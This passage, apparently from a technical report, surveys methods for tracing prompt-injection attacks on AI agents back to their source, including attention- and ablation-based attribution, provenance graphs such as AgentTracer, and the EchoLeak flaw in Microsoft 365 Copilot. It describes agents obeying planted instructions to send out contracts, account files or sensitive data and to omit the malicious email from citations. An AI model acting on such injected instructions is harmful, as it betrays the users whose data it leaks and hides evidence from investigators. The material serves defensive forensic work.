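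Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 long documents from each of three datasets: MuSiQue (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). They planted an instruction to give a specific wrong answer at five random places in each document, split the document into 100-word passages, and had each method return five passages. The table shows the results on MuSiQue, where documents average about 11,000 words. It includes AttnTrace, a later method from a team with some of the same members, who tested it on the same data.

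| Method | Share of named passages with planted text | Share of passages with planted text that it named | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% | 17% | 2 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |

No method could reach 100% in the second column on every document, because a planted instruction can straddle two passages, so more than five passages may contain planted text. TracLLM's first figure was 96% on NarrativeQA, where it took 645 seconds, and 98% on QMSum, where it took 359 seconds. With 20 random orders, ordinary Shapley values did about as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue but took 1,876 seconds. All times are from a server with data-centre graphics processors.

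Leave-one-out did badly largely because there were five copies, so removing one left four others written to produce the same answer. It would work much better on an attack with a single instruction, so these figures are a poor reason to avoid it in general.

The copies also explain why testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM while taking 1% of the time. In another test, the researchers planted two texts that worked only together. One stated a man's favourite phrase, and the other told the model to answer with that phrase. e2 and w1 work together in a very similar way. With GPT-4o mini as the model, testing each passage alone found 14% of the passages with planted text, and TracLLM found 95%. But the researchers counted both texts as malicious, so the test doesn't measure whether TracLLM can distinguish an instruction from a harmless fact.

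In the main tests, the planted instruction contained the wrong answer, and the model repeated it. A simple comparison of meaning between the output and each passage was right 72% of the time on MuSiQue. The results therefore provide less evidence about control influence. A test on a healthcare agent is closer to an agent investigation. The agent had 50 memory entries in its context, three of which the researchers had planted. TracLLM found all three, and removing the five entries it identified cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 0.

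Asking the model which passages it relied on is fast but unreliable. GPT-4o was much better at this than the small model, and 74% of the passages it named on MuSiQue contained planted text. That share fell to 56% when the planted text also told the model not to cite it.

### AttnTrace: using attention weights

As a language model processes a token, it computes attention weights, which control how much each earlier token contributes to its representation of the current one. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to estimate which passages influenced an output. It runs the context and the recorded output through the model and averages the weights between them across its layers.

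Averaging attention over all the tokens in a passage works poorly because attention concentrates on a few of them, often punctuation marks. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage. Attention also gets divided when several passages lead to the same output, which lowers each passage's score. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results. In many samples, a planted passage appears with fewer of its copies and gets more of the attention.

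AttnTrace was about as accurate as TracLLM on the two texts that worked only together, and took 21 seconds instead of 389. It is faster because it reads the attention weights directly instead of removing many different combinations of text and measuring how the output's probability changes.

A high attention weight doesn't show what the model would have done without the passage. AttnTrace tested this separately by deleting the five passages its method identified. On MuSiQue, with three copies of the injected text, this cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. An investigator can likewise use AttnTrace to shortlist passages, then test them by deleting them.

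Companies that sell access to closed models don't release attention weights, so for those models the researchers ran AttnTrace on Llama 3.1 8B, using the text the closed model had produced. It found 92% of the passages with planted text for outputs from GPT-5, compared with 93% for Llama's own outputs. They also tested it on a research paper with a hidden instruction asking AI reviewers for praise. GPT-4o mini had written a glowing review of the paper, which was more than 18,000 words long. AttnTrace ranked the passage containing the instruction first, in 36 seconds.

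### PromptLocate: finding the instruction

A passage can cause an action without being malicious. Wang, Zou and colleagues describe how Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because of a Reddit joke whose author wasn't attacking anyone. Conversely, if e3 contained a planted instruction that the agent ignored, e3 would be malicious but would have no influence on entry 6.

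*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches the suspect text for planted instructions without measuring what influenced the output. Its three-step method needs only that text, so it works even if the investigator has no access to the model that acted.

1. PromptLocate splits the text wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next. This can separate an instruction from the sentence around it.
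2. It looks for segments that contain instructions, using a modified version of a detector called DataSentinel. The detector asks a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains an instruction that distracted it. An instruction may be spread over several segments, so PromptLocate adds segments one at a time until the detector reacts, marks the last one added, and repeats the search on the rest.
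3. It looks for data that belongs to the attack, such as a false review the instruction refers to. This usually comes after the instruction and doesn't fit the rest of the text. PromptLocate measures the mismatch by how much less likely a language model finds the remaining text when the suspect segments precede it.

Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on eleven datasets with eight known attacks and eight designed to evade it, and reported that it located the planted text accurately. Wang, Geng and colleagues got much worse results on the long MuSiQue documents, where about 1,090 of the roughly 1,170 tokens that PromptLocate marked on average were harmless. They suspect the detector fails because it wasn't trained on long texts.

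Running a causal test first largely avoids this problem. When Wang, Geng and colleagues gave DataSentinel whole documents, it flagged every clean one as malicious. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it wrongly flagged 6% of clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the attack type.

The same order suits the supplier incident. A causal test would narrow the context to e2 and w1, and perhaps d1, since the agent couldn't send a contract it hadn't found. PromptLocate could then look for an instruction in each, and should mark the sentence about the contract in e2 and nothing on the supplier's page. A person can read so few passages unaided, but a detector helps when one of them is a 50-page document. Neither the causal test nor the detector can establish the author's intent.

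### Tests that run before the action

CausalArmor and AttriGuard, two defences from 2026, test what is causing an action before the agent may carry it out. CausalArmor checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message or writing a file. It computes the leave-one-out influence of the user's request and of each untrusted tool result, and flags a tool result S if

$$\bar\Delta_S>\bar\Delta_U-\tau$$

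where U is the user's request, the bars mean that each score has been divided by the length of the action, and τ is a margin the operator sets. With τ at 0, CausalArmor flags any tool result that influenced the action more than the user's request did. When it flags something, a language model removes the instructions from that result, and the software blanks out the agent's later reasoning. The agent then chooses its action again.

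DoomArena is a benchmark in which an AI attacker adapts its instructions to the conversation. Its attacks on an agent running Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 4% of the time with CausalArmor. With CausalArmor, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 74% to 71%, but running time rose by 38%.

If the operator saves CausalArmor's scores, an investigator can see which tool results had the most influence when the agent acted, calculated from the context it actually had. A blocked action also provides an ablation. For example, the agent proposed an email, the software cleaned one tool result, and the agent then did something else. This is weaker evidence than removing the passage alone, because CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's reasoning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this can make problems harder to diagnose. The operator has to keep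 the original tool result and reasoning as well as the cleaned versions, or the defence will destroy the evidence.

In the supplier incident, CausalArmor would probably flag both the mailbox search and the supplier's page, because the email depended on both. It treats each tool result as one unit, so its scores wouldn't show which of the three emails mattered. It also doesn't test searches and page fetches, so it would have no scores for entry 5.

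### Replaying the incident

Scoring the recorded call tests a single step. Replaying the run from an earlier point gives a better indication of whether the agent would have sent the contract if e2 had never arrived. The investigator removes e2 from entry 3, deletes everything the agent wrote or retrieved afterward, and lets the agent continue. The software must supply stored tool results and block real actions, or the agent could email the contract to the attacker again during the replay.

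The two tests can disagree because removing e2 only from the context just before entry 6 keeps any written plan to send the contract, as in NeuroTaint's check. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that leftover reasoning matters. When CausalArmor cleaned the flagged tool results but left the reasoning in place, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time, compared with 0.29% when it also blanked out the reasoning. A replay from entry 3 avoids the old plan, but the agent may open a file that it didn't open the first time, and the log won't contain a result for that call.

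Agents usually pick each token partly at random, so the same context can lead to different actions. If the agent sends the contract in 12 of 20 replays with e2 and in none of 20 without it, that is strong evidence that e2 mattered. If it sends the contract in only one of 20 replays with e2 and in none without it, that is almost no evidence. Even when the agent sends no emails in 20 replays, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the original email was a one-in-20 event, the investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Scoring the recorded call avoids this problem because it measures the probability directly.

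If the provider has withdrawn the model version that acted, or doesn't release probabilities, the investigator can score the recorded call with another model. Kim and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Substitutes with more than 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion identified nearly all. They also cite earlier work in which leave-one-out scores from models of very different sizes correlated at 0.94. Such scores are only a lead, because they measure how the substitute responds to the passages, rather than how the original model did.

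The investigator can rerun a closed model that is still available and compare the outputs. TracLLM does this with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. With GPT-4o mini and three planted copies, TracLLM found 90% of the passages with planted text. For a tool call, it would make more sense to compare the tool, the recipient and the attachment than the wording.

Removing a passage can disturb the agent's task. Taking out w1 removes the address, but it also removes the facts the agent needs for the briefing. The agent might then search for another page or report an error, and either could change what it does about the contract. Even removing irrelevant text can shift the probabilities, because they depend partly on the length of the context. Replacing one sentence with a neutral sentence of similar length disturbs the task less than deleting a whole email, and leaving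 an empty tool result in place ensures that the tool call still has a response. The investigator should also make the same kind of change to a harmless passage, such as e1. If that changes the score as much as changing e2 does, the test gives no evidence that e2 caused the action.

Wang, Geng and colleagues tested whether attackers could adapt to AttnTrace by writing planted text that misleads the model while attracting little attention. AttnTrace identified the planted text every time the attack worked, but each context had only one planted text, and all the tests used one small model. The researchers also split an instruction into four parts and scattered them through a document. When AttnTrace named five passages, it found between 77 and 87% of the passages with planted text, and when it named ten, it found between 88 and 98%. Current models mostly resisted the split instruction, so the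 researchers had to remove the user's instruction to make the attack work.

Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread an injected instruction's influence over so many passages that none stands out. They consider this hard in ordinary language, because an instruction tends to concentrate in a few sentences. An investigator who suspects this can remove all the untrusted passages at once. If the action stops, adding them back in groups will show which combinations restore it.

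## Walking back through a graph of events

Ablation explains one action at a time, but an injected instruction can cause several actions, and the investigator may have noticed only one. To find the rest, the investigator can turn the log into a graph, with things such as emails and files as nodes and the actions connecting them as edges, and follow the edges backward from the anomalous event. Security teams have investigated ordinary computer break-ins this way for over twenty years.

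### Tracing a break-in

Two researchers at the University of Michigan built an early tool of this kind, BackTracker, in 2003. The nodes in its graph are files, file names and processes (running programs). The edges come from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to read a file or start another program.

BackTracker reads the log from the last event to the first. Its graph starts with one node, such as an altered system file. If an administrator finds at 10:00 that the computer's login program has changed, that program is the starting node. BackTracker adds an earlier event only if it affected something already in the graph, early enough that it could have contributed to the change in the starting node.

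| Time | Event | Does BackTracker keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The web server creates file A | Yes, because the installer later read A |
| 9:10 | The mail program creates file B | No, because the installer read B too late |
| 9:20 | An installer reads file A | Yes |
| 9:30 | The installer changes the login program | Yes |
| 9:40 | The installer reads file B | No, because the change had already happened |

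The walk ends at the web server, which is where the administrator should look for the intruder.

In one test, the researchers left a vulnerable computer online for attackers to find. A day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Walking back from an altered login program narrowed this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events. Filtering out routine background activity left 24 objects and 28 events, few enough for a person to see that the attacker had come in through the web server.

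Some of these filters would be risky to use on an agent's log. One hides files that programs read but didn't write during the period studied, because an intruder usually has to change something. This filter would hide e2 if it arrived before the log began, since the agent only read it. BackTracker also ignores events that give an attacker little control, such as a change to the time a file was last opened. An investigator can't rule out events in an agent's log this way, because any text in the agent's context might contain an instruction.

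### When one process has read everything

BackTracker treats each process as a single node, so everything a process read before an action counts as a possible cause. This works for a program that runs for a few seconds, but one that runs for hours may have thousands of possible causes for each action, a problem known as dependence explosion.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu give the example of a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email was a phishing message, and its link made the Firefox browser download a program that let an attacker into the computer. Walking back from that program led to Firefox, and from there to 225 network connections, only one of them malicious. Timing didn't identify the malicious connection because Firefox saves files with a delay, and the connection closest in time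 to the download was to Google.

Their solution, BEEP, divides a process into smaller units. Most long-running programs have a main loop that handles one page, message or request on each pass, as did all 94 programs they examined. BEEP records where each pass begins and ends, and when one pass hands data to another. In the Firefox case, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified the phishing email.

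An agent also runs in a loop, but each pass receives the text from all the earlier ones, so dividing the run into passes doesn't separate the inputs. In the supplier incident, a graph that included every possible influence would connect the tool description t1, the emails e1, e2 and e3, the contract d1 and the web page w1 to the outgoing email. That graph would be no more useful than a label listing the whole context. A useful graph has to leave out most of these edges, and the methods for agents differ mainly in how they decide which to keep.

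When records are missing, a backward walk can stop before it reaches the source. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 security alerts at a large internet company. In one case, the log didn't show that Python had run a downloaded script, so an ordinary backward walk ended at the Windows file manager. Their tool uses a language model to look for the missing connection in file names and commands.

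Such tools still need checking. The company's previous tool, also based on a language model, had a high reported success rate, but the rate was 64.7% in a manual audit, mainly because the model had made up plausible explanations. *MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of language-model agents on 14 simulated or recorded attacks. On average, the agents recovered 92% of each attack, but about a third of what they reported wasn't part of it.

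### Recording an agent from outside

An agent's own log may record that the agent ran a script but not which files the script opened or which servers it contacted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captures these details by recording the agent from the operating system. It reads the traffic between the agent and its model at the point where the agent's software encrypts and decrypts it. It also records system calls made by the agent and by any program the agent starts.

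AgentSight uses three clues to connect a model's response to what happened next. It tracks which process started which, looks for actions within a fraction of a second of the response, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands from the response reappear in system calls.

In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a software project. The project's README file directed it to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent then sent an outside server a system file listing the computer's user accounts. AgentSight recorded the steps from the page to the outgoing connection and merged 521 events into 37. A second language model reviewed the merged events and judged them a likely attack. The test covered only one attack, and the paper gives no rate of false alarms on harmless builds. Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three tasks.

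AgentSight also records each prompt independently of the agent's own logging. It connects a response to its effects, but the investigator still has to work out which passage in the prompt led to the response. In the supplier incident, AgentSight would record a prompt containing all three emails, followed by a response asking to send the contract, but nothing in the record would connect that request to e2 in particular.

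### Graphs of what the agent was doing

Li and colleagues propose Agent-BOM, a record format that adds the agent's goals, reasoning and decisions to the graph. The name comes from a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. One layer of the graph contains lasting components, such as models, tools and stored memory, and the other contains the steps of a particular run. An auditor finds a suspicious node, traces backward to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks properties such as whether the user had authorised the action.

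Tools have their own nodes, so a path can lead to a poisoned tool description. Methods that examine only tool results will miss it. Li and colleagues tested the format on four constructed attack scenarios in the agent OpenClaw. The graph can represent complicated attacks, but four cases are too few to estimate how often an audit would find the right source.

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's run like a computer program. Programmers use graphs to show which statements in a program depend on which others, and AgentArmor builds a similar graph of prompts, tool calls and results. It uses a language-based analysis to infer which earlier texts led to each call. If an agent copies a code repository, for example, the analysis has to determine whether the user or a README file prompted the copying. AgentArmor is a defence, so it checks the graph against security rules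 before each call. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate to 3%, while the agent completed only about 1% fewer tasks. An investigator can use the same kind of graph after an incident.

### How AgentTracer works

AgentTracer, which Yao and colleagues published in 2026, was designed for investigations. It identifies the actions that the user didn't authorise and traces only those backward. This removes most of the graph, because an agent under attack usually spends much of its time on the user's real task.

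AgentTracer first cuts the log down to a manageable segment. Given an anomalous event, such as the deletion of a certain file, it searches the log for tool calls with the same operation and target. It takes the most recent match and keeps everything from the preceding user request up to that call. If it finds no injection in that segment, it moves to the next most recent match.

This cut can remove the source. In the supplier incident, the segment runs from entry 2 to entry 6, so it leaves out entry 1 and the tool descriptions. An injection can also arrive during an earlier request in the same conversation. If the employee had first asked for a summary of her new mail, the agent would have read e2 then, and the segment for the later briefing might not include it, even though the model would still have e2 in its context. If the first trace finds nothing, an investigator should extend the segment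 to the start of the session.

Next, AgentTracer builds a graph of the decisions in the segment. The user's request is the first node, and each item that a successful tool call returns or creates becomes another. AgentTracer reads the model's reasoning before each call to find which items led to the decision, and draws an edge from each one to the call's result. For example, if the agent registers a new access key after reasoning that a release page requires one, an edge connects the page to the key. AgentTracer ignores failed calls, since they can't have carried out a step of the attack.

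The user's request isn't detailed enough to show which calls were unauthorised, so AgentTracer divides it into steps and assigns each to one of 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, deleting or sending. A knowledge base lists what each kind of operation may involve. For example, sending a file usually requires finding and reading it first, so the user doesn't have to authorise those steps separately.

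In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check the payroll total in a spreadsheet and send a summary to an outside auditor if the total exceeds $1 million. AgentTracer checks each decision in three ways.

| Check | What it compares with the request | A call that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation itself | Deleting the spreadsheet |
| Target | The item, person or place involved | Sending the summary to someone other than the auditor |
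| Constraint | Amounts, conditions and confirmations | Sending the summary when the total is below $1 million |

Each check returns "satisfied", "violated" or "not applicable". For a decision r and a step f of the user's task, the combined result is

$$R(r,f)=\begin{cases}\text{misaligned} & \text{if any check is violated}\\ \text{aligned} & \text{if every check is satisfied or not applicable}\end{cases}$$

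A decision counts as authorised if it aligns with at least one step. If it aligns with none, AgentTracer marks all the edges that came from it as misaligned.

Sometimes the user lets a document supply the details. If she asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer lets the file determine the payee and the amount, but not authorise other payments or tasks. This limit is sensible, but a forged bill with the attacker's account number could pass all three checks. The payment would then look authorised, and AgentTracer would have no misaligned edge to follow.

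Finally, AgentTracer starts at the result of the anomalous event and follows misaligned edges backward until there are no more. If the walk ends at an item from outside, AgentTracer reports that item as the injection source and the log entry where it arrived as the injection point. The calls along the path form the attack chain. If the walk ends elsewhere, AgentTracer doesn't classify the event as an injection.

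This can connect calls that share no data, such as registering the access key and clearing the memory in the earlier repository example, if the model's reasoning shows that one step follows from the other.

### Tracing the supplier incident

The employee asked for a briefing, which requires finding and reading information about the supplier. Searching the mailbox, opening the contract and fetching the supplier's page would therefore all pass the three checks. Entry 6, where the agent sends the contract to an outside address, would fail the action check, so AgentTracer would start its walk there.

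The next step in the walk depends on what the model wrote. The table applies when AgentTracer treats the company's own contract as internal and the log contains one of these explanations.

| The model's reasoning | Where the walk ends |
|---|---|
| Before entry 6: the email asks for the contract to go to the address on the supplier's page | e2 and w1 |
| Before entry 6: the contract should go to the supplier's records address, as listed on its page | w1 |
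| Before entry 5: the email mentions a records address, so the agent should check the page. Before entry 6: the agent should send the contract there | w1 |
| No reasoning recorded | AgentTracer can't draw the edges |

In the first case, the graph connects two outside items to the email. Yao and colleagues describe a walk that ends at a single source and don't explain how to choose between two. The investigator would have to read both, or change each one and rerun the agent. The graph still helps because it gives each email its own node, which separates e2 from e1 and e3 even though all three arrived at entry 3.

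In the second case, AgentTracer makes the same mistake as a log search for the recipient's address. The model's output includes where the model found the address but not why it is sending the contract, so AgentTracer attributes the action to the supplier's page.

In the third case, the graph does connect e2 to w1. But fetching the supplier's page is a normal part of preparing a briefing, so AgentTracer treats that edge as authorised and stops at w1. An investigator can avoid stopping too early by continuing back through authorised steps whenever the apparent source contains no instruction. Here, one more step back leads to e2.

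### How well it performed

Yao and colleagues ran attacks from two existing benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and kept the logs of the successful attacks. They randomly chose 300 logs from each benchmark and mixed them with the ordinary requests and tool calls described earlier. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Dataset | Recognised the injection | Found the injection point | Malicious calls recovered | Reported calls that were malicious |
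|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 98.67 | 93.33 | 89.24 | 91.11 |
| InjecAgent | 96.00 | 95.00 | 91.25 | 96.00 |
| Average | 97.34 | 94.17 | 90.25 | 93.56 |

The paper calls the measure in the last column path precision. On average, AgentTracer found the exact log entry in 94.17% of attacks, and 93.56% of the calls it reported belonged to the attack.

Ordinary calls outnumbered the malicious ones in any given attack by about 3,000 to 1, but the test was probably easier than that ratio suggests. AgentTracer discarded almost all the ordinary calls in its first step, when it found the relevant request. It then had to separate only a few malicious calls from the legitimate ones in that request.

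In a second test, Yao and colleagues ran eight methods on the same 100 attacks. These included the methods already described, AuthGraph, which compares what an agent did with what it had permission to do, and ARGUS, a defence that tests how context affects the agent's decisions.

| Method | Recognised the injection | Found the injection point | Malicious calls recovered | Reported calls that were malicious |
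|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Codex, reading the raw log | 93% | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| OpenClaw, reading the raw log | 89% | 69% | 45% | 50% |
| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48% | 91% |

The first column is the least informative, because every log contained a successful attack. A program that called everything an attack would score 100%.

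AgentTracer's lead of 18 percentage points in finding the injection point is too large to be chance in a sample of 100. AgentArmor recovered more of the malicious calls, but nearly half of the calls it reported were legitimate. That may be acceptable when the investigator mainly wants to avoid missing damage, since a person can review the extra calls.

Codex, without any special tracing method, did as well as ARGUS at finding the injection point and better than three of the other specialised methods. An organisation without a tracing tool could reasonably start by giving the log to a general-purpose agent, then check its answer. But Codex recovered fewer than half of the malicious calls, so it would be a poor way to work out the extent of the damage.

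The comparison doesn't include TracLLM, AttnTrace or PromptLocate, so it doesn't show whether AgentTracer would find the source more often than they would. Yao and colleagues argue that methods which score passages can't reconstruct a sequence of calls, but an investigator who only wants to find the source might not need that sequence.

Yao and colleagues also tested which parts of AgentTracer matter, using a different set of 100 attacks. The full system found 91% of the injection points. It found 74% when they replaced its graph with one that only connected each call to the next, and 64% when they replaced its detailed account of what the user had authorised with a language model's direct judgement of whether each step matched the request. The second result suggests that vague requests are a major obstacle and that writing out what the user allowed makes a large difference.

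### Why NeuroTaint scored so low

NeuroTaint found only 40% of the injection points in Yao and colleagues' test, although Cai and colleagues had reported an F1 score of 0.928 for it. Cai and colleagues tested whether NeuroTaint could tell that text from an untrusted source had reached or influenced a consequential action, whereas Yao and colleagues required it to find the exact log entry where the injected instruction first appeared. NeuroTaint recognised 98% of the attacks in Yao and colleagues' test, which fits fairly well with Cai and colleagues' evidence that it can detect an attack.

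Finding the right entry is harder when several items affected the action. In a repository task, the agent might need a legitimate page, a list of files and the result of an earlier malicious call before it can take the last step. If NeuroTaint predicts that removing any of these would prevent that step, it can report the wrong one as the source. Yao and colleagues make this objection to all methods that work by removing context.

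NeuroTaint is also poorly suited to these attack chains, because it looks for a connection between a source and a sink and doesn't need to report the steps between them. This fits its results, since 91% of the calls it reported were malicious but it found fewer than half of the malicious calls. The logs were also already finished, so NeuroTaint couldn't have inserted its markers in the text before the agent read it.

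Part of the gap may come from how Yao and colleagues ran the test. When no complete version of a competing method was available, they rebuilt it from the published description, and they don't say which methods they rebuilt. They also ran every method on the same model, which makes the comparison more even, but a method designed around another model may do worse. The 40% figure is good evidence that a method can detect an injection without locating it, but weaker evidence of how Cai and colleagues' own software would perform.

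### Gaps in the evidence

All the tracing tests used attacks that had succeeded, but a real investigator also has to consider harmful actions with other causes. The tests don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute one of those to an injection. Yao and colleagues checked its judgments on 100 logs without attacks. After excluding the steps where the agent really had departed from the request, they found that it wrongly marked 13 of 369 steps (3.5%) as unauthorised. But they didn't run the backward walk on these logs.

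The AgentTracer paper argues that wrongly marking a single step matters little, because AgentTracer reports an injection only if a path of unauthorised steps leads back to outside content. But such a path can exist without an injection. If an agent misreads a harmless web page and deletes the wrong file, the deletion is unauthorised and the path leads back to the page, so AgentTracer would classify this as an injection under its published rules. The investigator has to read the page to see whether it contains an instruction.

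The method also depends on the model's written reasoning, which providers of cloud models sometimes hide, as Wang and colleagues note in their AgentArmor paper. Even when the reasoning is available, it may give a false or incomplete explanation. AgentTracer checks that each decision in the reasoning matches a call the agent made, so it doesn't include invented actions. But it can't confirm that the item the model mentioned actually influenced it. An investigator can test this by removing the item and rerunning the agent.

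For attacks that pass through memory, the only evidence is the exploratory test on 45 cases, which AgentTracer's main results don't include.

AgentTracer also can't follow an attack inside a program. If an injected instruction makes the agent run a script, and the script then copies files and contacts an outside server, the agent's log may contain only one tool call. Yao and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, connecting that call to operating system records, such as those AgentSight collects. An investigator could then trace the outgoing connection back to the script, the tool call that ran it, and the text that prompted the call.

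## Emails and documents that misdirected office assistants

The tests of AgentTracer and NeuroTaint used logs that contained the text of every item the agent read. A company that rents an office assistant usually has much less, because it gets only what the provider's audit log includes. It also can't rerun the provider's model on a stored context. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, is a useful case for working out how much an investigator could learn from those records. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions.

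### How EchoLeak worked

The attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't need to open. When she later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot searched her mailbox for relevant material and could add the email to its context, alongside internal documents. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information from that context in the web address of an image in Copilot's answer. Her browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information outside the company.

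Aim Labs, the research department of the startup Aim Security, found the EchoLeak flaw. The original account, Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), is now on the Cato Networks website because Aim Labs has become Cato AI Labs. Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on 11 June, the day Aim Security made it public.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The case study calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use, not that it had a known victim.

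Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first attack on a widely used AI product to require no specific action from the user. Willison saw it as an extension of an attack already found in a dozen products, in which an assistant puts private data into a link. The two views are compatible, because Ravia says the earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious item or were severely limited in what they could leak.

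TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* describes attacks on email summaries, where the employee has asked about a particular email and an investigator would naturally start tracing from that email. In EchoLeak, the employee's question didn't refer to the malicious email, so it wouldn't direct an investigator there.

Neither account of EchoLeak describes an attempt to trace the attack from Copilot's logs. Aim Labs planted the email, so its researchers already knew where the instructions came from. An investigator of a real attack would start with leaked data, or perhaps an employee's complaint about a broken image, and would have to search a mailbox of thousands of messages.

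### Why the email was hard to find

Copilot's answers normally refer to the items they draw on, so an investigator might start with those references. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to its recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot followed that instruction, so the answer the employee received didn't mention an outside email. Reddy and Gujral say any visible effect would have looked like a broken link or image.

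The model writes the references, so an injected instruction can change them. An email missing from the references could still be the source of the instruction. GPT-4o's citations in the TracLLM tests had the same weakness. Reddy and Gujral suggest requiring assistants to cite permitted sources for their claims. This might block some harmful answers, but an investigator would still need a list of sources that the software recorded independently of the model.

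The email was also worded as a request to a person and never mentioned AI, so searching the mailbox for messages that address an assistant would miss it. Ravia considers the main warning sign to be that an email from outside the company referred to information beyond its own contents. A supplier might reasonably ask about its invoice, but has no good reason to ask for the most sensitive information in whatever else the reader has open.

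The topic of the employee's question wouldn't help an investigator much either. Aim Labs' long test email had sections on different workplace subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. A question about any of these subjects could therefore bring part of the email into the context. Aim Labs didn't know exactly how Copilot chose what to retrieve, so an outside investigator couldn't reliably predict which questions would retrieve the email. But the repetition would be obvious to anyone who opened it. An ablation would have to remove the whole email, since every section contained the instructions.

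The outgoing request also looked harmless. Copilot's web page allowed images only from certain domains, so Aim Labs sent the request to a Microsoft Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server. A network log that records only domain names would show a connection to Microsoft. The attacker's address appeared later in the full URL, which was also in Copilot's answer.

In EchoLeak, an investigator could find the source by searching the mailbox for the attacker's address, an advantage that the supplier incident lacks. Copilot could write the address into its answer only if the address was somewhere in its context, and in this case it was in the malicious email. The address and the instruction can also be in separate items, as in w1 and e2, so an investigator who finds the address should check that the same item contains an instruction.

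The attack also worked in conversations with several questions, and it could leak anything in the context, including earlier messages. Suppose an employee asks Copilot about a confidential budget and then about parental leave. Copilot retrieves the budget to answer the first question and the malicious email to answer the second, and its second answer leaks the budget. An investigator who examined only the items Copilot read for the first question would miss the email.

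### What Microsoft's audit record contains

Microsoft's audit log has an entry for each interaction with Copilot. According to Microsoft, Copilot creates these entries without extra configuration if the organisation has auditing turned on. The table summarises what an investigator can learn from the documented fields.

| Question | What the audit record contains |
|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, when and in which application? | The user, the time and the application |
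| Which items did Copilot access? | An identifier for each, with details such as its name, type and sensitivity label |
| Which document did the employee have open? | Its identifier, in a separate field called Contexts |
| Did Copilot search the web? | An entry for Bing web search, which doesn't identify the pages |
| What did the employee ask, and what did Copilot answer? | Only the identifiers of the messages |
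| Which passages of each item reached the model? | No documented field |

For the supplier incident, a record like this would identify the three emails and the contract and show that Copilot had searched the web. It wouldn't contain the sentence in e2 that asked for the contract. The documented fields also don't include an email's sender, so the investigator would have to look up each message in the mailbox to see which came from outside.

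Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record of an employee using Copilot in Word with a document open. The record's list of accessed resources is empty, and the document appears only under Contexts. If that document contained an injected instruction, an investigator who checked only the accessed resources would conclude that Copilot had read nothing.

The two pages also differ on whether the list of accessed resources includes emails, which the audit documentation lists but the overview omits, mentioning only files and documents. To check its own system, an organisation can put a harmless email with a distinctive phrase in a test mailbox, ask Copilot about it and look for the email in the resulting record. It should do this before an incident, since a later test would show only how the version running at that time behaves.

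Identifying the model can be difficult too. The documentation has fields for the model's name, version and provider, but in the Word sample they are empty, and in another sample only the name is filled in, as "DEEP_LEO". That isn't enough for an outsider to repeat the run with the same model.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, the log could also omit files that Copilot had read, until Microsoft reportedly fixed the problem on 17 August 2025. A file's absence from a record from before then is therefore weak evidence that Copilot didn't read it.

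### Getting the text of the conversation

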